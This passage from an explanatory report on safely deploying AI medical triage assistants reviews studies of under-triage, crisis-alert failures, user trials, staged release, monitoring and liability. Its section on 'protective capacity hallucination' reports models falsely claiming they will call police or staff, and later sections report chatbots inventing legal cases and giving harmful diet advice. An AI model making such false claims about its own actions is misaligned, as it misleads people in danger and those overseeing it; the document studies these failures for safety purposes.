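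In a supplementary test, all 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta were correct. It therefore seems to recognise emergencies with classic symptoms better than those that are still developing. The model's own confidence would not have exposed its errors. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, that confidence averaged 79% on correct answers and 76% on wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the difficulty of each case.

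Comments from friends and relatives mattered only in borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two triage levels. A remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts overall were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. Where there was one right answer, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. The clinic should still test for this effect, because patients often mention what their families think.

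Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test could not rule out an important one. The model under-triaged 17.0% of urgent and emergency cases with Black patients and 14.3% of those with White patients. The true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for White patients.

### Crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US telephone service. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts. They wrote each scenario with and without medical findings, and ran the resulting 14 vignettes in 16 variations each, for a total of 224 responses. The banner appeared in only four of the 14. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when the message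 also included normal laboratory results, which don't indicate suicide risk.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, as calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Thinking about a specific method usually indicates higher risk, yet the banner appeared in one of the six vignettes with a method and three of the eight without. The pattern is weaker across individual responses, where the banner appeared in 16 of 96 (17%) with a method and 25 of 128 (20%) without. One scenario accounted for 23 of those 25. In their reply to reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

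The banner is therefore better described as "unpredictable" than "inverted", but the fault is serious either way, since the banner was missing from 80 of the 96 higher-risk responses. The researchers counted only the banner, so these figures don't show whether the answers themselves offered help. The clinic's crisis alert should have its own trigger, which nothing else in the message can switch off. Testers can check this by adding irrelevant details, such as a normal blood count, and confirming that the alert still appears.

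### How much depends on the test

The 52% figure attracted wide attention. In a detailed reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it rests on four vignettes describing only two illnesses. One of the original study's reviewers had made a similar point, adding that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the answers. Including the four textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the service fails real patients, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

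Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the 60 vignettes to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variation, in which the patient was a White man, friends made no comment and there was no obstacle to care. They rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping every fact, and a doctor checked the rewrites. When a model answered in free text, two of the six models acted as judges and converted its main recommendation into a letter.

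| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | All 60 vignettes: acceptable level | Four emergencies: under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points between formats, but the under-triage rate for the four emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. The judging models rated every free-text miss a C on the triage scale. Yet the answers to the two symptom-only cases, where most of the misses occurred, told the patient to be seen that day. They told the patient with ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. They told the patient with asthma to go to urgent care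 or the emergency room within hours. The scale had no level for same-day care, and the judging models had instructions to ignore conditional advice. Of all the free-text answers, 60% gave such advice, making a hospital visit depend on information that the model did not have.

Models can also look better when they answer in free text. In an earlier experiment, the same team gave five models a different asthma case. Three of them chose the emergency room in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when they answered in their own words.

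The reply shows that 52% is not a stable rate for leading models, and that a triage test should report results for more than one format. It can't show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors, because the researchers did not test that service, which was unavailable in their region. The models also gave new answers in each format, so some of the differences may come from changes in the advice as well as in the scoring.

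One of its results even counts against ChatGPT Health. The six models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs of the asthma case with test results and the original prompt. ChatGPT Health chose option C instead in 13 of its 16 responses, including its response to the identical prompt. Because the format was the same, the difference must come from the model or the product built around it.

The symptom-only asthma case remains a problem for all the models, which mostly recommended less urgent care than the emergency room in every format. Doctors disagree about whether that was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating such a patient, but the doctor who audited answers for the reply did not think the case had to count as an emergency. The reply did not examine the crisis banner, so the finding about it also stands.

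### OpenAI's response and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT Health, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The service is meant for conversations where it can ask follow-up questions. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of people had access and that the company was still improving the service's safety before a wider release.

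The objection is partly fair, because the prompt discouraged questions, but it assumes that a longer conversation would correct the errors. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models read conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in instalments and rated the urgency after each instalment. The researchers measured agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

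The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they had a complete written record. They did worse with the conversations, and reading more of a conversation didn't significantly improve their scores. They could pick out danger signs mentioned later on, but their ratings stayed close to what the opening complaint suggested. On 50 conversations where the rater could choose when to decide, three clinicians scored about 0.9 and the best model scored 0.30. The models only read these conversations, most of which were AI-generated, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they asked the questions. It does suggest that more information won't help much unless the model can use it.

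*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). The cases and scoring differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the lower rates do not prove that models have improved. Models also recommend unnecessary care. In Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison, older models did this more often than doctors, and changing the patient's tone or gender often made it worse.

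### Claiming to have called for help

A system can recognise an emergency and still leave the patient without help if it falsely claims to have called someone. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) uses the title phrase for a model's claim to be taking a protective action that it cannot take. A patient who reads "I've alerted the on-call nurse" may stop looking for help and wait.

Lee gave eight models a role, such as assistant at a water park or a bar, without telling them what they could and couldn't do. None of the models had tools for contacting anyone. Each model responded to each of 17 situations 100 times, for a total of 13,600 sessions. In some situations, one person described what had happened, while in others the people involved argued in front of the assistant. Lee counted "I'll call the police" as a false claim, and also "do you want me to call the staff?", because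 it implies that the assistant can. Lee did not count advice to tell a member of staff, who would call the police.

The table averages Lee's results over six everyday disputes and injuries, and adds two cases of violence between partners.

| Model | Everyday: one person's account | Everyday: several people | Partner violence: several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 97% | 6% |
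| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16% | 44% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18% | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 34% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 4% | 81% | 6% |

The clinic's patients usually write alone, so the first column is the most relevant, but its averages combine situations with very different results. GPT-5.6 made a false claim in 95% of sessions about an injury in a dispute over a poolside spot, but in at most 2% of sessions about each of the other five situations. A developer who tested only one or two situations could easily miss the problem.

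False claims were rare in cases of partner violence, though the injuries were often worse. When one person described such violence, no model made a false claim, and each of the eight referred the person to a crisis hotline in at least 76% of sessions. Lee suggests that training has given models a specific response to well-known crises, but in other situations pushes them to help without teaching them what to do when they can't act. This explanation fits the results, but Lee did not test it. Some models may also have treated a scene with several speakers as role-play. Each situation had only one wording, and none was set in a clinic, so the rates don't predict how the clinic assistant will behave.

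Having a real person to refer to helps some models, but telling a model who is on call is not enough. When a crew member on a plane asked for help with a burned passenger, Claude and GPT made no false claims, Gemini made them in 8% of sessions, and Grok made them in every session.

A product should report only actions it can confirm. The safest way to ensure this is to stop the model from writing statements about what the product has done. When the software sends an alert, it can add fixed text: "We sent your message to the on-call nurse at 2.04. Nobody has accepted it yet." Once the nurse accepts, the software replaces the second sentence with the nurse's name and the time. A separate check should block any draft in which the model says it has called, booked or notified someone. If the alert fails, the product should tell the patient at once and give the number to call.

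### What one more emergency costs

The clinic assistant now finds 95 of the 100 daily emergencies and wrongly escalates 5% of the other 9,900 messages. Suppose a more sensitive trigger found 99 of the emergencies but wrongly escalated 15% of the other messages.

| | Current trigger | More sensitive trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies found | 95 | 99 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,485 |
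| Total referrals | 590 | 1,584 |
| Share of referrals that are emergencies | 16% | 6% |

Each day, the change finds four more emergencies and adds 990 false alarms, or about 250 for each extra emergency found. It is worth making if missing an emergency does more than about 250 times as much harm as a false alarm. The confidence threshold is based on the same kind of comparison.

The harm of a false alarm depends on how the clinic responds. If a nurse phones each patient for five minutes, finding one more emergency takes about 21 hours of nurses' time. That seems well worth it for a stroke or a heart attack. If the assistant sends everyone straight to the emergency room, about 250 people make a needless trip for each extra emergency found, some of them pay a large bill, and the crowding delays treatment for other patients. The clinic can set a low threshold for a nurse's call and a higher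 one for advice to go to hospital.

The value of the change also depends on which emergencies it would find. The clinic gains little if the four extra patients each day would have called an ambulance anyway, but the change may save lives if they have unusual symptoms and would otherwise have gone to bed. The clinic can find out by reviewing past emergencies that only the more sensitive trigger would have caught.

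More false alarms can also make nurses less attentive. Under the current trigger, they see about five false alarms for every emergency, and under the other they would see 15. If this led them to dismiss 5% of the real emergencies they now act on, they would deal properly with 94 a day, fewer than the current 95. Penda Health's experience with excessive alerts suggests this is a realistic danger.

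### When no staff are free

At five minutes a call, the current trigger creates 49 hours of work a day and the more sensitive one creates 132. Suppose the clinic has 60 hours available a day, enough for 720 calls. The more sensitive trigger would flag more emergencies, but if nurses took its 1,584 referrals in no particular order, they would reach only 45 of the 99 emergencies among them.

Sorting the queue prevents most of this harm. If nurses first call the 590 patients that the current trigger would have flagged, they reach the same 95 emergencies as before. They then have time to call 130 of the other 994 patients, where they would find about one more emergency every two days, so the more sensitive trigger is hardly worth having until the clinic has more staff.

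Every escalation also needs a route that doesn't depend on the clinic's staff. If nobody accepts a case within the time limit, the software should pass it to the next person on the list. The last entry must be a service that is always open, such as the ambulance service or a national advice line. The patient usually has to call that service themselves, so the first message should include its number and a deadline: "If nobody has phoned you by 2.15, or if you feel worse, call an ambulance." Advice that depends on a reading needs a similar fallback for patients who can't take one.

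When the clinic has no nurse on duty, the assistant should not offer a call back. It should tell the patient that nobody is available, so that they can look for help elsewhere straight away. The clinic should also expect to be short of nurses when demand is heavy, since a flu outbreak brings more messages and false alarms while some nurses are off sick.

None of the experiments above tested what happens after a system raises an alert, so the clinic has to test that itself. It can send dummy emergencies through the system at random times, with the staff's knowledge, and record how long it takes for someone to accept each one. The slowest cases are more informative than the average, because prompt responses on weekday mornings can hide an hour's wait at 4 a.m. on a Sunday.

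## Testing with real users and monitoring after release

Dummy emergencies can show whether staff respond to an alert, but not whether a worried patient will mention the symptom that should trigger it or follow the assistant's advice. To learn that, the clinic has to test the assistant with real people before release and keep checking it afterwards.

### A trial of people using chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to work through medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

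The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions that influenced their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

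When the models received the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if the chatbot users' rate was about a third, the control group's was about 47%.

The results for choosing the right level of care were less stark. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. In a summary on their research group's website, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to go for help, which matters most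 to a patient. Chatbots may still affect that decision. With 600 responses in each group, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

### Where the advice got lost

The transcripts show that communication broke down twice. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a user |
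|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first failure was that users left out facts the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only partial information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

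The second failure occurred between the model's answer and the user's decision. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many users included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

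Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The model should have asked the first participant how the headache began.

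Similar losses would quickly reduce the clinic assistant's accuracy. Suppose 98% of its answers are right when the patient has described everything important, but 10% of patients leave out something that makes the answer wrong, and 10% of those who get a right answer misunderstand it. Only about 79% of patients (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9) would then do the right thing. A better model could raise the 98% by at most two points, whereas better questions could reduce omissions, and clearer advice could reduce misunderstandings, by up to ten points each.

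### Why cheaper tests did not predict this

Developers often test medical models on exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions about a condition while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so it doesn't test either of the steps where communication broke down.

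The researchers also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o took the participants' place, playing a patient who had read the scenario and was consulting one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, doing better than the real participants on both. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing care, and did not predict which ones they would find hard when naming conditions.

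Other researchers have found the same problem outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models simulating users across 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, reports that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones.

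Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults cheaply. If the assistant fails with a simulated patient who cooperates and writes clearly, it will probably fail with a real one. But a good score with simulated patients is weak evidence that the product is safe.

### Do newer models do better?

The trial has two main limits. The participants were healthy people reading about invented symptoms. Someone in pain might describe the problem more fully, because they can feel it, or less clearly, because they are frightened. The models were also from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers replies that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But triage tests such as the one of ChatGPT Health used prewritten prompts, so they don't measure how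 well people now communicate with chatbots.

More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the facts. A newer model would have to be better at getting those facts from the patient. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested this in July 2026 with models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveal the danger over later messages. Each model handled every case twice, once without instructions and once when told to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

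| Behaviour | No instructions | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary the patient could read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Giving advice before asking questions can be unsafe, because a patient who reads about bland food and rest may close the chat before reaching the questions at the end. The models were more careful when the patient's first message sounded alarming. In response to "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warnings and asked questions. When the patient suggested a pulled muscle or food poisoning, the models tended to accept that explanation.

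The instruction did not ensure that the models asked the right questions. In one case, a patient with diabetes has skipped their insulin, which can be fatal, but thinks they have food poisoning. Hua and colleagues ran this case again with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up in one of the three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger. The study is small, with one run per combination and no human clinicians for comparison, so it can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that the weakness seen in the Oxford trial persists in models from 2026. A clinic should write a test for each fact that would change its advice and check that the assistant asks for it.

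A product designed around the interview may do better. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE asks questions to fill gaps in the information it has, then summarises its understanding and invites the patient to correct it. The final diagnosis was on its list of possibilities in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. Because the patients and their symptoms were real, the result is more relevant to a clinic than a test on invented cases. However, the study had no control group, and every patient had a doctor's appointment within five days, so it did not test whether people would have made good decisions on AMIE's advice alone.

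There is also some evidence that AI can help people choose care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of a platform built specifically to assess symptoms. After using it, patients were less uncertain and used health care more appropriately. A much larger trial in China compared DeepSeek with ordinary search engines. Its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), lists an enrolment of 6,360 people and a completion date of July 2025, but no results. Participants answered once unaided and again after using their assigned tool, so the trial should show how much each tool changed their decisions.

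### What the product has to beat

A model's own score predicts little about what its users will do, so the clinic should test patients and the assistant together and include a comparison group. If Bean and colleagues had tested only chatbot users, they would have learned that people often chose the wrong care, but not that people with a search engine did just as badly.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the product. Brodeur and colleagues accepted only adults whose main language was English and who could use a computer rather than a phone. They excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Those were sensible precautions for a first study, but the results don't apply to a patient who writes in Hindi on a phone.

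The standard a product should meet depends on the task. Perfection is a reasonable standard for tasks that ordinary software can do without error, such as blocking a dose above the legal or clinical maximum. It is a poor standard for advice about symptoms, because nobody meets it and withholding a useful product can also harm people.

Comparing the product with a professional makes sense if the product will replace one. In the AMIE study, blinded reviewers rated the system's diagnoses and the doctors' as similar in overall quality, but judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had been given AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the study can't show how they would have done without that information.

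For someone with no access to a professional, the fair comparison is a web search or their own judgement, which is a much lower standard. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, had 5,000 US adults assess written cases before and after searching the internet. Searching improved their diagnoses slightly but did not improve their choice of care. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time. Purpose-built tools are not reliably better. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that symptom-assessment apps were moderately accurate on average but varied widely, with the worst at 11.5%.

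The clinic should compare the assistant with whatever its patients would otherwise do, which differs between patients. Suppose the assistant leads to the right decision for 75% of people who write at night, compared with 45% for a web search and 90% for a call to a nurse. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients would make the right decision.

| What patients would otherwise do | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
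|---|---|---|
| 700 search the web, 300 phone a nurse | 585 | 750 |
| 300 search the web, 700 phone a nurse | 765 | 750 |

The assistant does more harm than good if more than two-thirds of its users would otherwise have phoned a nurse. A product can therefore outperform a web search in a trial and still make care worse, if people choose it over a better source of advice because it is convenient. The clinic can reduce this risk by offering the nurse's number alongside the assistant, and it should ask participants what they would have done without the assistant.

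The clinic also has to count dangerous errors separately, because a product that makes fewer mistakes overall than a web search but misses more heart attacks should fail the comparison. A trial large enough to detect a change in ordinary decisions will usually be too small to detect a change in dangerous errors. For example, the clinic needs about 790 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 50% in right decisions, and each group may include only a few emergencies.

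### How many cases a safety claim needs

A run of cases with no failure proves less than it seems to. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

About 300 cases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%, as in the calculation for confidence thresholds. At the clinic, that could still mean up to 100 failures a day. In general, the number of failure-free cases needed to rule out a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate. The last column of the table assumes that a nurse takes three minutes to check each case.

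| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 15 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |

If one case fails, the clinic would need about 475 cases instead of 300 to support the 1% claim. It must also decide on the number of cases in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good will eventually get good results.

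The cases have to be different from one another and typical of the product's use. Thirty cases run ten times each count as only 30 cases, because a model that misjudges a case once will often misjudge it again. Testing on rare events requires a much larger random sample. Only one in 100 of the clinic's messages describes an emergency, so the sample would need about 30,000 messages to include 300 emergencies. The clinic could find emergencies faster by looking up patients who went to hospital within a day of writing, though this would miss patients who should have gone and didn't.

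In the AMIE study, supervising doctors watched all 100 conversations live and never had to stop one. By the same rule, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Conversations can also contain errors without needing to be stopped. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats.

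### Releasing in stages

Checking 30,000 cases before launch would be very expensive for any clinic, so some of the evidence has to come from real use. A staged release limits the harm while the clinic collects that evidence.

In the first stage, the assistant can draft replies that nobody sends, while nurses answer patients as usual. The clinic compares the drafts with the nurses' replies and reviews the disagreements. The drafts can't hurt anyone at this stage, but the clinic also can't learn how patients would respond to them.

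The next stage should involve a small number of patients under close supervision. In the AMIE study, a doctor followed each conversation on a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if the patient asked, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Afterwards the doctor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. Such close supervision is too expensive for daily use, and this stage can't show how patients fare without it.

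The clinic can then let the assistant handle one type of message, such as questions about appointments, for a randomly chosen tenth of patients. Random selection gives the clinic a comparison group with little extra work, as it did for Penda Health. The clinic should expand the assistant's use after a set number of checked cases rather than weeks, because a quiet month provides little evidence. Each new language, clinic or type of question starts with close supervision again.

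### Updates and live sampling

A test result applies to the version the clinic tested. Hornick (2026), in *ChatGPT generates more consistent, favorable COPD patient education than other AI models*, quotes researcher Rachana Phadke's warning that "a newer version is not necessarily a better one". The advice is sound, although the evidence behind it is modest, since Phadke's team had two lung specialists score chatbots' answers about a chronic lung disease. Developers can also change a model without changing its name. Hua and colleagues used OpenAI's "chat-latest" and noted that the name doesn't identify a fixed model. It refers to whatever version is current. The clinic should insist on a fixed version and test any replacement before switching.

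The clinic should compare the two versions case by case when it retests. If the current version makes 40 errors in 2,000 saved messages and the new one makes 30, the new version may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 15. The clinic needs to read those 15 before accepting the update. It should also keep the answer format the same, since the format alone can change a triage score, and add new messages regularly so that nobody tunes the product to a familiar test. If the update changes how the assistant asks questions or words its advice, the clinic also has to repeat the test with patients.

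Between updates, the clinic can sample live conversations. If it checks 100 random drafts a day, which takes five hours, it will find about 14 errors a week at the usual 2% error rate. An alarm set at 23 errors a week would go off by chance less than once a year, and would detect a doubling of the error rate within a week about 85% of the time. The sample should include whole conversations, because a final answer may look sensible to a reviewer who can't see that the assistant never asked about diabetes. The clinic also needs enough conversations from each group of patients to compare their error rates.

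### Incident reports

Random sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one patient a day, a daily sample of 100 out of 10,000 messages has a 1% chance of including that patient, and the clinic would wait 100 days on average to see a single case. The clinic will usually hear sooner from a patient, a nurse or the local emergency department, provided they have an easy way to report a problem. Targeted checks also help, such as reviewing cases where a patient writes again within a day or goes to hospital soon after the assistant told them to stay at home.

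A useful incident report includes the whole conversation, the model version, the instructions and the documents the assistant retrieved, so the developer can reproduce the fault. The clinic should send it to the developer, in addition to making any report the law requires, because the developer's other customers may have the same problem. The clinic should then turn the incident into a permanent test case.

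*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used this method with cases that had reached regulators because of incorrect triage. The symptom checker chose the right level of care in 91% of them and gave safe advice in 94%. These results are encouraging because someone had already misjudged these cases. But the test can't reveal mistakes that only the symptom checker would make, so a product also needs its own incident reports. A low number of reports doesn't prove that the product is safe, because many patients never learn that the advice was wrong.

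### When to withdraw a product

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. Researchers had tested an earlier version in a randomised trial, but that version could give only prewritten replies. The company that ran Tessa had since added generative AI, so the trial's results did not apply to the new version. The association said that nobody had told it about the change, and users found the fault before it did. The association was also closing its staffed helpline, so users lost both services.

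The clinic should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the assistant, because after launch it will have money and reputation at stake. Some failures should lead the clinic to shut the assistant down at once, such as telling a patient that a nurse is coming when nobody has sent an alert. Others, such as 23 errors in a weekly sample, should lead it to halt any expansion and investigate. The nurse in charge of a shift needs the authority to switch the assistant off without asking the manager who bought it.

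A clinic also needs a practical way to withdraw the assistant. Nurses would need 833 hours a day to write every reply themselves, compared with 33.5 hours to check the flagged drafts. A clinic that has cut its staff to match the lower figure can't switch the assistant off without leaving messages unanswered, even if the assistant proves dangerous. It can keep the previous version ready to restore, and it can withdraw the assistant from one type of message at a time. In case a fault affects every type, it also needs an agreement with another provider to take urgent messages, and it should practise the handover in advance.

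## Who is responsible when the system is wrong

Switching off a faulty assistant protects future patients, but the clinic still has to answer to the patients it has already harmed. Being responsible can mean having a duty to prevent the error, having to explain it afterwards, or having to repair the harm, for example by correcting a decision or paying compensation. The table sets out a reasonable division of these duties for the clinic assistant.

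| | Prevent the error | Explain it | Repair the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the product, state its limits, fix reported faults | Give the clinic its logs and technical findings | Pay for harm that the product's defects cause |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Choose suitable uses, keep guidance current, staff the reviews | Tell the patient what happened | Treat the injury, correct the record, compensate the patient |
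| Professional (a nurse) | Check drafts with reasonable care | Record what they checked and changed | Usually leave payment to the employer |
| User (the patient) | Answer the assistant's questions as well as they can | Describe what they read and did | Bear a loss only after ignoring a clear and specific warning |

A nurse who approves a wrong draft may have failed to prevent the harm and may be the best person to explain it, but few nurses could afford to compensate a patient who lost a kidney. Whoever can stop the error most easily should be responsible for preventing it, and whoever holds the records should be responsible for explaining it. The patient should be able to seek compensation from a single organisation. The clinic is the obvious choice because most patients will never have heard of the developer, and the clinic can recover the money from the developer if the product was at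 fault.

### A company answers for its chatbot

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused a refund, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

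In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) held the airline liable for misleading information from its chatbot. Rivers decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Rivers also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

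The decision is narrow for such a well-known case. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had given the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might win a case about the same wrong answer. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't settle whether well-drafted terms would have protected it. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the airline's chatbot may have given only scripted replies.

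Tribunal decisions like the one against Air Canada do not bind the courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Still, it is hard to dispute the decision's central point that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, because the company chooses what the chatbot is for and can correct it, while the customer can do neither.

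### Lawyers and invented authorities

A lawyer who files a brief containing invented cases is responsible for it, even if a chatbot wrote every word. *Mata v. Avianca* made this widely known in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of them involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

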